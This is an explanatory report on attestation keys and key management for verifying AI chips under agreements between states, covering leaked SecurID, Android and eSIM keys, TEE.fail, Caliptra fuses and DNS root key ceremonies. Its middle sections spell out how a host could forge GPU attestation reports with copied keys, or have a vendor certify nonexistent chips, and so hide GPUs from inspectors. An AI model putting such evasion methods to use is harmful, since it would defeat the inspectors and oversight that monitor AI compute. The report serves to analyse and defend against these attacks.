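A SecurID token is a small device that displays a new number every 30 to 60 seconds, which its owner types when logging in. *The RSA SecurID Problem* (2011) explains that the token calculates the number from the time and a secret key, called its seed. The employer's server repeats the calculation with its own copy of the seed. Anyone with a copy of the seed can therefore produce the right number without the token.

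In March 2011 RSA, the maker of SecurID tokens, detected an attack in progress on its network. In its *Open Letter*, RSA told customers that the intruders had taken information related to SecurID. According to eWeek, neither the letter nor the parent company's filing with the US financial regulator identified the information. SiliconANGLE (2011) reported that about 40 million tokens were in use in 30,000 organizations.

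RSA said it was confident that the stolen information didn't allow a successful direct attack on a customer. This could be true even if the intruders had every seed. To log in as a particular employee, they would still need to learn the user name, the PIN and which token the employee carried. But they could do that with a deceptive email, for example.

In June, RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen information to try to attack the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, which stopped the attack. SecureIDNews' *RSA answers questions regarding security breach* (2011) reports that RSA then expanded its offer to replace tokens. Replacing a token makes sense if someone has copied its seed. Former RSA employees told Wired in 2021 that the intruders had taken the seeds, but RSA has never published how many.

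SIM cards and SecurID tokens use a shared secret, so a second copy has to exist outside the device. Attestation can avoid this weakness because a chip that signs with a private key can keep the only copy, unless the factory injected the key and kept a record of it.

### Shared Android keys and an eSIM key

For years, Android phone makers put the same private attestation key into every phone in a batch. Android's compatibility rules suggested sharing each key among at least 100,000 units, so that apps couldn't use it to track one person. The makers loaded these keys in the factory, so copies existed outside the phones from the start.

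Many attestation keys have leaked. Hobbyists trade them online because a phone with modified software can use one to pass the checks that banking apps and games use to detect modification. It is often unclear whether a key came from a manufacturer's files or from a phone that stored it badly. Google learns of some leaks because people publish the keys, and it lists the affected certificates as revoked. Every unmodified phone in the batch that shares the key then fails the same checks, which is one reason Android has moved to keys that Google issues remotely.

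An eSIM is a SIM built into a device, and it downloads a subscription from a phone company instead of arriving with one. The phone company's server will send a subscription to any chip with a valid certificate. In July 2025 Security Explorations, a Polish research group, announced that it had extracted the private key behind such a certificate from a single card running software by Kigen, a British company. With that key, the researchers downloaded subscriptions from several large phone companies and read the secrets inside, which only a genuine eSIM should be able to do.

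Kigen traced the weakness to an industry test profile (a sample subscription for trying out devices) and issued a fix. Its technology is in more than 2 billion SIMs, though not all of them necessarily had the flaw. The phone companies' servers accepted the requests because the certificate was real and Kigen's chips had passed the industry's security certification.

### TEE.fail and the person who has the machine

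In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech announced TEE.fail, an attack in which someone who possesses an Intel or AMD server processor can extract its attestation keys and use them to forge attestations. SecurityWeek reports that these keys also undermined confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs, so someone could run AI workloads without the attested protections.

The copied keys came from the server's main processor, so the attestation result would be false even if the GPU's own key remained secret. Confidential computing on a GPU relies on the main processor to establish that the GPU is trustworthy and to manage the connection to it. A verifier therefore has to check the processor's report as well as the GPU's, and the processor's report may be forged.

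AMD (2025) said it planned no fix because SEV-SNP is not designed to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) took the same position on its own processors. Yet *πCreds (2026)*, a paper on issuing digital credentials with such hardware, observes that extracting the key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". A host party would have physical access to thousands of these machines.

| Secret | Where someone copied it | Devices covered | How it came to light |
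|---|---|---|---|
| SIM keys | Between card makers and phone companies | At least hundreds of thousands, reportedly millions | Leaked intelligence documents, five years later |
| SecurID seeds | RSA's systems | Unknown; about 40 million tokens were in use | RSA detected the intrusion |
| Android attestation keys | Often unknown | Up to 100,000 phones or more for each key | People published and used the keys |
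| Kigen eSIM key | A card in the researchers' hands | One card, though others had the same flaw | The researchers announced it |
| Processor keys in TEE.fail | Servers in the researchers' hands | The processors they came from | The researchers announced it |

None of these copies was discovered through a failed signature check. The researchers wanted credit for their work, and the Android hobbyists had little reason to hide. The two intelligence agencies wanted secrecy, and their operation stayed hidden until a whistleblower exposed it. A host party that copied device keys would also want secrecy, so an inspecting party shouldn't be reassured by a lack of known cases.

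### A forged report that passes every check

Suppose a host party has declared 10,000 H100s in one data hall. It has copied the device key from one of them, moved that GPU to a hidden site, and connected an ordinary office computer in its place. The inspector then runs the usual attestation check.

- **Nonce:** The computer puts the inspector's nonce in a new report.
- **Measurements:** The computer fills in the values that the inspector expects. These are easy to find, since NVIDIA publishes them. The computer also reports that secure boot is on and debugging is off.
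- **Signature:** The computer signs with the copied key, so the result is as valid as one from the GPU.
- **Certificates:** The host saved the GPU's certificates before moving it. They are genuine and lead to NVIDIA's root.
- **Revocation:** NVIDIA hasn't heard about the copy, so its server confirms that the certificates are good.

The software accepts the report, and reading it more carefully wouldn't reveal the forgery, because every field contains what a real H100 would have sent.

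How long the forgery works depends on which secret the host copied. If the host has only the attestation key, the forgery should fail after the next relevant firmware update, because the new firmware gives the GPU a different attestation key. The host would then have to bring the GPU back and extract the new key. An inspector could exploit this by requiring updates at unpredictable times. But if the host has the identity key, it can create a new attestation key on the office computer and certify it. A copy of the fused secret that the GPU uses to derive its keys would also still work after the update.

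Copied keys can also harm an honest host. An inspecting party with a copy could forge a report showing that the host ran forbidden firmware, then accuse it of cheating. A host that had cheated could claim that a genuine report was forged. Once both sides know that copies may exist, a valid signature is no longer enough to settle such a dispute.

### Evidence from outside the report

To catch the office computer, the inspector needs information that the copied key can't supply.

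A copied key may be exposed if two machines both use it. If the hidden GPU did confidential work for a customer, the customer and the inspector might check the same certificate with NVIDIA in the same week, from different parts of the world. Only NVIDIA could notice this. The host can avoid the problem by never asking the hidden GPU for a report, since it can train an AI model without one. Duplicate use is more likely to expose a key that many people share, such as a leaked Android key.

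*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's attestation doesn't address where a machine is, and proposes network location as separate evidence. Response times limit how far away the responding machine can be. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds came from at most about 200 kilometres away. This check would expose a copied key used on an office computer in another country. It wouldn't expose one used on a computer in the declared data hall, where a host trying to evade the check would put it. The measurement locates the copied key and provides no information about the GPU.

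The inspector could send a large calculation along with the nonce and demand the answer within seconds. An office computer would miss the deadline, because an H100 is hundreds of times faster at the arithmetic used in AI. But the host could meet it by passing the calculation to the hidden GPU or to a spare one in the same hall. The test would therefore show only that the host has some GPU available, not which one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* makes the same criticism of earlier schemes that recompute a remote machine's results to check them.

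That paper's own method is meant to identify the individual chip. GPUs of the same model differ slightly in how long they take to reach different parts of their memory, and the pattern can act as a fingerprint. This is promising here because the fingerprint comes from the silicon rather than a vendor's key, so copying the key doesn't copy the fingerprint. But the host controls the machine that reports the timings, so it could record them before moving the GPU and play them back later, unless the inspector can vary the test in ways the host can't predict.

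Facilities already meter their electricity, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates such monitoring as ready for coarse detection of large AI training runs. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw up to about 7 megawatts. One missing GPU would change the total by 0.01%, too little to notice. If 2,000 were missing, the hall would use 1.4 megawatts less than expected at full load. The host could make up the difference with other computers because, as Ansari notes, power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing.

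**Physical inspection.** An inspector in the data hall could pick a GPU by its identifier, disconnect it from the network and send it a challenge through the inspector's own equipment. An office computer holding a copy of the GPU's key could then no longer answer in its place, so the host would have to produce the real GPU or explain its absence. This is the strongest of the tests, but the host must agree to give the inspector access. It also can't detect a copied key if the GPU is present, and the host can move the GPU after the inspector leaves.

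The inspector might catch that earlier stage by looking for signs that someone has opened the equipment. Ansari argues that no chip can be expected to resist a state indefinitely, so a treaty should aim for this kind of tamper evidence, comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods. The approach works only if taking the key leaves a mark an inspector can find.

### When the vendor endorses chips that don't exist

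A vendor that cooperates with the host party doesn't need to copy a key, because it can generate a new one and certify it for an invented chip. The resulting reports pass the same checks as before, and some of the outside evidence disappears. Each invented chip has its own key, so no duplicate can turn up. Firmware updates don't cause a problem, and no real chip shows signs of tampering. If the inspector asks the vendor whether the certificate has been revoked, the vendor will confirm that it is good.

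Under an agreement that limits how many chips a country may have, inventing chips is useful when they stand in for real ones that have gone to a secret site, as in the earlier example of an endorsing authority's stolen key. Otherwise, it seems pointless because it raises the official count. A list of public keys from the first day would not protect against the vendor, because it would already include the false ones. The vendor can also make its invoices and serial numbers match the false keys.

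The vendor could also build 2,000 extra GPUs and declare none of them. This requires no forgery, since attestation gives no information about a chip that never sends a report. Even if the signatures are reliable, an inspector needs some other method to count the total number of chips.

For NVIDIA's products, the concern would arise most directly if the United States were the host party, because NVIDIA is an American company. The scheme might not require the company's leadership to take part. According to NVIDIA's 2026 documentation on certificates for the TPMs in its network switch trays, which connect GPUs, the company runs the root authority through an internal service and keeps an intermediate authority at its headquarters. The authorities that certify individual devices, however, belong to particular manufacturing facilities. Even without access to the root authority, someone who controlled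 one of these could certify trays that don't exist. The GPU certificate chain also includes a provisioning authority, but the tray documentation doesn't establish that NVIDIA organizes it the same way.

Each switch tray's TPM has a second key that the TPM's manufacturer, not NVIDIA, certifies. Requiring proof that the same TPM holds both keys would make it harder to fake a tray, because two companies would have to take part. The GPU chain lacks this safeguard, since NVIDIA makes every signature above the GPU's own keys in the chain of five certificates.

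Physical inspection can still detect invented chips, and it is more likely to succeed when there are more of them. If 2,000 of the 10,000 certificates are false and the inspector asks to see 20 GPUs chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one that doesn't exist is about 99%. If only 100 are false, the chance is 18%, and the inspector would need to ask for about 300 GPUs to reach 95%. The host must not know the choice in advance, and each GPU must answer a challenge while disconnected from the network. Otherwise the host could put the right label on another GPU, or on a GPU case with only a small computer inside.

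Conversely, a vendor that answers to the inspecting party could make a compliant host appear to be in violation. It could revoke the certificates of GPUs that the host has kept where it promised, so that they appear to be missing. It could also certify a nonexistent GPU in the host's name and forge a report that it runs forbidden firmware. The host would then have to prove that it had never owned the chip, and the vendor's records would be the main evidence against it.

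## Revoking and replacing keys that are fixed in hardware

A vendor can withdraw a certificate within minutes because the record of valid certificates is on a server, but it can't withdraw a value stored in a chip's fuses. How much anyone can repair after a leak therefore depends mainly on whether the part that has to change is inside the chips.

| What failed | What has to change | Can anyone repair chips already in use? |
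|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing key | The key hash that each chip accepts | Only if the chip has a spare hash and can reject the old key |
| Device key | The secret in one chip | Checkers can reject the old key, but the chip needs a new secret before it can prove its identity again |
| Endorsing authority's key | Every certificate signed with it | Yes, once someone has established which keys are in real chips |
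| Key for reference measurements | The certificate that checkers rely on | Yes, without touching the chips |
| Signature algorithm | The code that checks signatures | Not if that code is read-only |

### Why a fused hash needs a spare

A company can't overwrite the hash of a leaked key with the hash of a new one, because a fuse can change from zero to one but not back. About half of the bits in a typical 384-bit hash are ones, and the new hash would need ones in all of those roughly 192 places. The chance of that is about 1 in 2^192 for any new key, which is too small to find a suitable key by trial and error.

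Intel's Boot Guard has one fused hash per machine and no spare, so computer makers were still releasing firmware signed with leaked keys in 2025. The only complete repair is to replace the hardware, which would cost $300 million for 10,000 AI chips at, say, $30,000 each.

Caliptra avoids this problem with its 16 slots for hashes of the vendor's keys. In the reference fuse map from CHIPS Alliance, each slot has three revocation fields, one for each signature algorithm that the chip supports. The factory writes the hashes, while the revocation fuses stay open for use in the field. A replacement would go roughly like this:

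1. Before the chips ship, the vendor generates several key pairs, and the tester writes a hash for each into the fuses.
2. After a leak, the vendor signs new firmware with a spare key. The chip finds the matching hash in its fuses and accepts the firmware.
3. The owner installs the new firmware everywhere, including in the backup copy.
4. The chip sets the revocation fuse for the leaked key and from then on rejects anything signed with it.

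Doing step 4 too early is dangerous because the chip will reject the backup copy, if it still has the old signature, when that copy is needed. Waiting too long is also dangerous, because someone who runs altered firmware under the leaked key might be able to set the revocation fuses for the vendor's spare keys. The chip would then accept only firmware signed with the leaked key.

The vendor also has to store the spares separately, or a thief may take them all at once, as happened with MSI's image-signing keys.

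Under an agreement, the host party has the machines and may prefer to keep a leaked key working. An inspector can check part of the repair remotely, because the certificate that Caliptra writes at startup covers an index number for the vendor key that approved the current firmware. But CHIPS Alliance doesn't list the revocation fuses among the certificate's contents. A host could run properly signed firmware during an inspection and go back to the leaked key afterwards.

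### What a security version number can and can't stop

A vendor uses a security version number to retire old firmware that it signed and later found to be faulty. This doesn't protect against someone who has the signing key, because they can put any version number on altered firmware. A thief could choose the highest possible number and have the chip raise its counter to match. The chip would then reject the vendor's genuine firmware until the vendor issued a version with the same number, and the vendor could never use the counter to retire firmware again.

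The counter helps more when the leaked key is one that a safer key had approved. The vendor can issue a new list of approved keys with a higher version number, and chips that have raised their counters will reject the old list.

Each increase of a counter uses up fuses, so counters eventually run out. Caliptra's fuse map reserves 16 bytes for the version of its main firmware. If each increase sets one bit, the vendor can retire old versions 128 times, which should be plenty. The more practical problem is that once the counter is raised, nobody can go back to the previous version, even if the new one has a serious fault. A careful operator therefore installs an update and runs it for a while before raising the counter.

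This repair is easier to verify than a key revocation, because Caliptra's startup certificate gives both the version number in the fuses and that of the running firmware. An inspector can, for example, reject any chip that doesn't report at least version 12 in its fuses.

### Rejecting a copied device key

A checker has three ways to stop accepting a copied device key. All three are harder to use in a data centre with no outside connection, which an agreement might require to stop anyone sending data out or commands in.

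An inspector can carry a **revocation list** into the building as a signed file, and even 10,000 entries would take up well under a megabyte. But if a new list arrives only once a month, a checker may keep accepting a copied key for up to a month after the vendor revokes it.

An **online status check** returns a certificate's current revocation status, and CHIPS Alliance recommends that vendors run such a service for their factory certificates. However, the checker needs a connection to the vendor. Inspectors could send the chips' reports out of the building and check them elsewhere, but both sides would then have to agree on a channel for the reports and on how to stop anything else from leaving through it.

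A checker can keep an **allowlist** of the device keys it trusts without contacting the vendor, but someone has to update the list whenever a chip is replaced. If 5% of 10,000 chips fail each year, that is about ten changes a week, and each change is an opportunity to add a false key. The inspector would want to see the old chip leave and the new one arrive.

None of these methods repairs the chip. If a thief steals the factory's file of device secrets, the inspector can reject all 10,000 keys. But an honest host with those 10,000 working chips then can't prove anything about them until they get new secrets.

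### Owner-added entropy

Caliptra lets an owner add random bits to a chip after delivery. CHIPS Alliance calls this field entropy (entropy here means randomness that an attacker can't predict). The chip mixes the new bits with its factory secret to derive a second identity:

> factory value = KDF(device secret, label)
>
> owner value = KDF(factory value, owner's random bits)
>
> private key, public key = KeyGen(owner value)

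The procedure has five steps.

1. The owner instructs the chip to write random bits into the fuses reserved for them.
2. At the next restart, the chip calculates a new owner value and a new key pair from it.
3. The chip uses its factory key to sign a certificate for the new public key.
4. The owner checks that certificate, makes sure that it came from the chip in question, and records the new public key.
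5. From then on, the owner checks all the chip's reports against the recorded key and no longer accepts the factory key's word for any other.

Someone who copied the device secret in the factory can still calculate the factory value, but not the owner value, which also depends on 32 bytes of owner randomness that didn't exist at the time of the theft. The fuses hold these bytes, and the thief would have to try up to 2^256 combinations to guess them.

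CHIPS Alliance's main specification divides these 32 bytes into two 16-byte slots, while its reference fuse map divides them into four 8-byte fields. The difference matters to an owner who wants to save some bytes for later. Sixteen bytes give 2^128 possibilities, too many for anyone to search, but eight bytes give only 2^64, which a state with a large data centre might be able to search. An owner should therefore fill two of the 8-byte fields at a time, which allows two changes of identity over the chip's life.

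### The limits of a second identity

The first enrolment is the weak point because the procedure has to work even if someone has copied the factory secret, and that person could use the factory key to certify a false owner key. The factory key's signature is therefore not enough on its own. CHIPS Alliance requires an enrolment process that a remote attacker can't intercept, which probably means connecting to the chip directly before it goes on any network.

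The new bits are also stored in fuses, so they protect only against copies made before the owner wrote them. If the owner returns a faulty chip to the vendor and someone there reads its fuses, that person gets both secrets. CHIPS Alliance excludes attacks that open the chip's package from its threat model. A second-hand buyer may find both slots full, in which case the chip still works but its identity can't be changed again.

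If the new key leaks, no general online service can report it as revoked. The owner has to keep an allowlist or revoke a certificate higher in the chain, which may affect many other chips.

For an agreement between states, the scheme's most important limit is that it protects the owner, who would normally be the host. A host that supplies the random bits can keep a copy. If it also has the factory secret, perhaps from a cooperative vendor, it can calculate the new key and forge reports as before. The host could perhaps fill one of the two slots and the inspecting party the other, so that neither knows all the bits. But the inspecting party's bits would have to reach the fuses without the host seeing them, and the host could still open the chip later.

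### Android's alternative: frequent new certificates

Remote Key Provisioning is Google's replacement for the attestation keys that Android phones once shared. Google introduced it with Android 12 in 2021 and required it for phones that launched with Android 13.

Each phone creates its own key pair, and the maker reads out only the public key in the factory and uploads it to Google. Once the phone is in use, it generates new attestation keys and sends Google a certificate request signed with the original private key. Google looks up the matching public key in the list of uploads and returns short-lived certificates. The phone repeats this whenever it needs more, and different apps get different keys so that they can't use a shared key to link their data about a user.

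A stolen attestation key soon becomes useless under this scheme, even if nobody notices the theft. Google can also refuse to renew a suspicious phone's certificates without affecting any other phone. Renewals are unlimited, whereas a Caliptra owner gets two.

Unlike Android's method, Caliptra's changes the device's underlying secret. A thief who copies the secret behind an Android phone's factory key can therefore request new certificates as easily as the phone can, until Google finds out. Android's scheme also depends on the list of keys that manufacturers upload, so a dishonest manufacturer could upload keys for phones that don't exist.

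An isolated data centre could use short-lived certificates if somebody carried the requests out and the certificates in. With monthly certificates, 10,000 chips would need 120,000 certificates a year, which computers can easily sign. Delivery is harder, because one late batch would leave every chip in the building without a valid certificate.

### When the signature algorithm fails

So far the attacker has needed to steal a private key or copy a secret. But RSA and elliptic curves, the two common families of signature algorithm, are secure only because the best known methods of calculating a private key from its public key would take far too long. If somebody finds a much faster method, attackers could calculate the private key for any RSA or elliptic-curve public key without stealing anything.

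Replacing a weak signature algorithm is difficult on a chip because the read-only code that checks the first piece of firmware contains a particular algorithm, which the vendor chose several years before the chip shipped. An update can add a better algorithm to later stages, but an attacker who can break the original one would forge the first signature and replace those stages.

Spare keys are little help if they all use the broken algorithm, but they do gain the vendor some time. The fuses contain only hashes of the public keys, and nobody can calculate a private key from such a hash. A spare stays safe until the vendor publishes its public key or releases firmware signed with the spare, because the public key has to go out with the signature.

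### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

This stopped being a remote worry on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company had found mathematical flaws in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, which include the ML-DSA signatures in Caliptra. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they have moved up the replacement of their own older cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

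The statement named no algorithms and gave no figure for the cost of an attack, so it is not enough on its own to conclude that a particular chip's firmware signatures or attestation reports can be forged.

Outsiders have tried to work out more from the advice the US National Security Agency published on December 2. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that it tells organizations to look for most elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but doesn't flag RSA. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, infers that 256-bit curves, such as the very common P-256, are broken or much weaker than anyone thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency already preferred P-384 and long RSA keys in its earlier guidance.

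Browser makers have since given Valsorda's reading more support. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) points out that Chrome is about to stop trusting intermediate certificate authorities that use P-256, while it still accepts those with 2,048-bit RSA keys, which cryptographers considered weaker until this week. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) adds that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, though cryptographers use that word even for attacks that may still require a great deal of computation. The evidence points to P-256 but is still indirect.

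If P-256 is weak, an attacker could take a device's public key from its certificate and calculate the private key without touching the device. Intel's attestation for its server processors relies on P-256, and according to Garrett most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. Caliptra and AMD's SEV-SNP are less exposed because they sign with P-384.

Garrett estimates that extracting a key from a TPM in a laboratory costs some tens of thousands of dollars at most, so a mathematical attack that costs more than that adds little danger for a single device. But a host party that wanted 2,000 invented chips could get them all with one attack on the endorsing authority's key, and it might find even $100 million worth paying.

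### Two signatures from different families

The National Security Agency recommends giving priority to firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust when moving to post-quantum cryptography, because these "may be difficult or impossible to update after acquisition" (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). The agency expects some equipment to need replacing. From January 1, 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

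Chip designers would be mistaken to respond by putting a single post-quantum algorithm into read-only code. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an AI-discovered attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. No production system used HAWK. At the end of November, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA. The research doesn't break ML-DSA in practice, but Otto quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. NIST (2026) has assessed the research and remains confident in its standards.

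Caliptra 2.1 certificates carry two signatures, one made with P-384 and one with ML-DSA, so a forger would have to break both algorithms. If either were broken, the other would still protect the certificates while the industry looked for a replacement. However, an ML-DSA signature takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for a P-384 signature.

Two signatures help only if the verifier requires both. A verifier that accepts either one, perhaps to stay compatible with older equipment, is only as secure as the weaker algorithm. Requiring both still does not protect against a copied secret, because Caliptra derives both private keys from the same fuses.

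### Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates expire

Microsoft spent much of 2026 replacing keys on a very large number of machines at once. Most PCs rely on three certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011 for UEFI Secure Boot. Two expired in June 2026 and the third in October. Microsoft had prepared replacements in 2023.

The new certificates had to go into two of the four sets of data that UEFI keeps in flash memory. Microsoft could update the list of approved keys itself, with its existing Key Exchange Key. To replace the Key Exchange Key, it needed an update signed with the private half of each machine's Platform Key, which belongs to the computer maker. Microsoft had to collect these signed updates from the makers before it could distribute them through Windows. A maker that had closed down or lost its Platform Key couldn't provide a signed update.

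Microsoft sent out the new certificates in stages, starting with models on which earlier installations had worked, because faulty firmware can reject the update or fail after it. Machines could still start after the old certificates expired, since UEFI firmware ignores expiry dates. A machine without the new certificates keeps running on the old ones, so its owner may not notice for years that it can't accept new boot software or new lists of forbidden programs signed only with the new keys.

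Installing a new certificate doesn't remove the old one. Attackers have bypassed Secure Boot with an old, faulty Windows boot program that was validly signed, and a machine stays exposed until its owner revokes the old 2011 certificate. Revoking it also stops old recovery disks from starting, so Microsoft at first left the decision to administrators.

This was close to the best case for replacing keys. The old keys hadn't leaked, the date was known 15 years ahead, and the data was in rewritable memory. It still required every computer maker to cooperate. If a firmware key leaked, a chip vendor would have to do the same work in a hurry, using fuses that can be written only once.

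### The power to switch off another state's chips

A government may object that any party able to revoke keys could use that power against it. The United States could order an American vendor to revoke keys during a crisis, and a rival that had agreed to revocable chips might lose its data centres. This objection is serious, but its strength depends on which kind of revocation the agreement allows.

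A chip can keep running the host's AI models after its device certificate is withdrawn, but the host can no longer prove what the chip is doing, which could put the host in apparent breach of the agreement. If each party keeps its own allowlist, removing a chip from one has even less effect, because an inspector who does so changes only what that inspector will accept.

Short-lived certificates give the issuer more power than they seem to, because it can cut off particular chips without the visible step that a revocation list requires. If certificates expire monthly, the issuer only has to stop sending new ones, and it can blame a technical fault.

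The main danger comes from revocation fuses, because a signed update that revoked every firmware key a chip accepts would permanently prevent it from starting. The host's best protection is to require its own signature on firmware as well as the vendor's, as Caliptra allows, so that it can examine each update before deciding whether to sign it. This works only if the host can understand the update, which probably requires the source code.

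The same veto lets a dishonest host refuse to revoke a key that has leaked. This is a better risk to accept than having all of a chip's keys revoked, which makes the chip unusable, because a refusal is easier to detect and undo. The inspector can see from the version number in the fuses that a chip hasn't retired its old firmware, and can then stop relying on the chip's reports and raise the matter with the host.

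The host can always destroy its own chips. According to CHIPS Alliance, a Caliptra chip can move from any lifecycle state to a final one called Scrap without a token, and it then erases the secrets in its fuses. This helps the host retire equipment safely, but the host could also use it to destroy evidence, and a saboteur who reached the right interface could scrap the host's chips.

The parties could agree on a waiting period for revocations, as well as on who must approve them. Thirty days' notice would give the host time to object or to install firmware signed with another key, but anyone with the leaked key could still use it during those thirty days.

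## Key ceremonies and shared control of signing keys

Anyone who can use a private key alone can bypass rules about who must approve a signature. An HSM stops that person from copying the key but not from signing with it. Careful organizations therefore divide control of their most important keys among several people and use those keys only in a key ceremony, a scripted, witnessed and recorded procedure.

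### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that an attacker can't substitute a false address unnoticed. Like certificates, these signatures form a chain, which begins with a single root key pair. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, store a copy of the root public key.

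The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), part of the non-profit ICANN, keeps the private DNS root key in HSMs at two sites, in California and Virginia. The key signs only other keys, which Verisign uses to sign the root's data from day to day, so IANA needs it only about four times a year.

### A ceremony in order

About a dozen people attend, and IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* sets out their jobs. A ceremony administrator carries out most of the steps. An internal witness makes sure the administrator follows the script, and records every deviation. A second administrator and a second witness stay in the ceremony room while the first pair is in the safe room, so nobody is ever alone in either room. Two safe controllers, an outside auditor and a Verisign representative also attend.

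At least three cryptographic officers must also attend. Each site has seven, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires them to be from organizations unconnected with ICANN or Verisign. In 2020 they included people from Russia, Tanzania and Uruguay.

1. Everyone passes fingerprint and retina scanners. Nobody enters or leaves until the work is done, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020).
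2. The safe controllers open two safes. One contains deposit boxes with the officers' smart cards, and each officer has the physical key to one box. The other contains the HSMs and a laptop.
3. The administrator starts the laptop from a DVD that nobody can write to, so the system software can't carry over changes from an earlier session.
4. Three of the seven cards go into an HSM, one after another, and activate it. All the cards have the same PIN, which IANA publishes, so the protection comes entirely from who has the cards. The officers must stay for as long as the HSM is active.
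5. The HSM signs the keys that Verisign will use in the coming quarter. Each signature lasts at most 21 days, and their periods overlap by at least five days, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains.
6. The administrator shuts the HSM down, and the equipment goes back into the safes in sealed, numbered bags that would show signs of opening.

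The script has a space beside each step for a witness's initials and the time. IANA streams the ceremony on YouTube and publishes the script, and members of the public can apply to attend.

Couriers carry encrypted backups of a new key to both sites before anyone uses it. Under the policy, if they lose track of even one package, the key counts as compromised and must never go into service. A separate master key protects the backups. IANA has split this master key among seven more outsiders, any five of whom can recover it. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share.

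### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On February 11, 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff in California found they couldn't open one of the safes. A locksmith spent 20 hours drilling out the lock while employees guarded the room in shifts. The ceremony took place on February 16, four days late, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. The delay did no harm because valid signatures already existed for the weeks ahead. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) adds that the Virginia site, a complete replica, was available if the repair failed.

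The next ceremony was a harder test because the outside officers couldn't travel during the pandemic. Four of them mailed their deposit-box keys to California in tamper-evident bags, and ICANN's staff acted for them while they and the auditor watched online. To avoid another such ceremony soon, ICANN had the HSM produce signatures covering nine months instead of three.

The HSM still required three cards, but everything needed to activate it was now in one building with the employees of one organization. The bags and the video could have exposed misuse but not prevented it. This was a reasonable choice for the DNS, since the alternative was to let the signatures expire. Rival states should agree on their emergency procedure in advance, because an emergency, real or invented, is a strong excuse for bypassing a quorum.

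### The new root key of October 2026

IANA replaced the root key on October 11, 2026, for only the second time. According to a timeline from NOG.fi, a group of Finnish network operators, the pandemic stopped the first preparations, and IANA then abandoned a key it had generated in 2023 because the HSMs were reaching the end of their life. IANA generated the present key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. Most resolvers adopt a new key automatically once they have seen it for 30 days. Before the change, ICANN found that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had done so.

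The change went as planned. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's October 15 statement that it was looking into reports of some affected systems. ICANN will revoke the old key on January 11, 2027. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found only isolated failures. One administrator's older Linux servers could no longer look up signed domains, and email piled up. An ASUS router's firmware contained only the old key, so its owner was in much the same position as someone whose chip has a single fused hash.

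ICANN plans to generate the next key in April 2027 with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve algorithm. It made that plan before Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in older cryptography, and may have to reconsider if it chose a 256-bit curve.

### What browsers ask of certificate authorities

Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites, must also hold key ceremonies under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, which the industry first adopted in 2011. For a new root key, the section *CA Key Pair Generation* requires the authority to write a script and follow it. A qualified auditor must watch the entire process or review a video of it, then report on whether the authority followed its procedure and protected the key.

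An intermediate key that another company will operate needs the same treatment. If the authority operates the key itself, the section only recommends a script and a witness. A chip vendor's factory keys would fall under this looser rule, since the vendor usually runs both the root and the intermediates. But the requirements cover only website certificates, so chip vendors don't have to follow them.

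A GoDaddy report on root keys generated in August 2025 states that its Starfield authority followed its own certificate policy and put appropriate procedures in its ceremony script. The company was therefore measured against rules it had written. Unless an inspecting party approves the script beforehand, an audit could confirm only that the company faithfully followed a bad procedure.

Even a perfect key ceremony protects only rarely used keys. A chip factory uses its intermediate key all day, and someone who misuses that key does not need to tamper with the root key.

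### Splitting a secret

IANA uses secret sharing for its master key. In a k-of-n scheme, any k of the n holders can recover the secret, and any smaller group learns nothing about it. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, encodes the secret as a point on a curve.

For k = 2 the curve is a straight line. If the secret is 7, the dealer (whoever splits the secret) picks a random slope, say 3, and gets

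> f(x) = 7 + 3x

The three holders receive f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 and f(3) = 16. The first and third can together calculate the slope, (16 − 10) / 2 = 3, and extend the line back to f(0) = 7. The first holder alone knows only one point, and a line through that point can have any value at f(0). For k = 3 the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and larger values of k use polynomials of higher degree. Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the size of a share reveals nothing about the secret.

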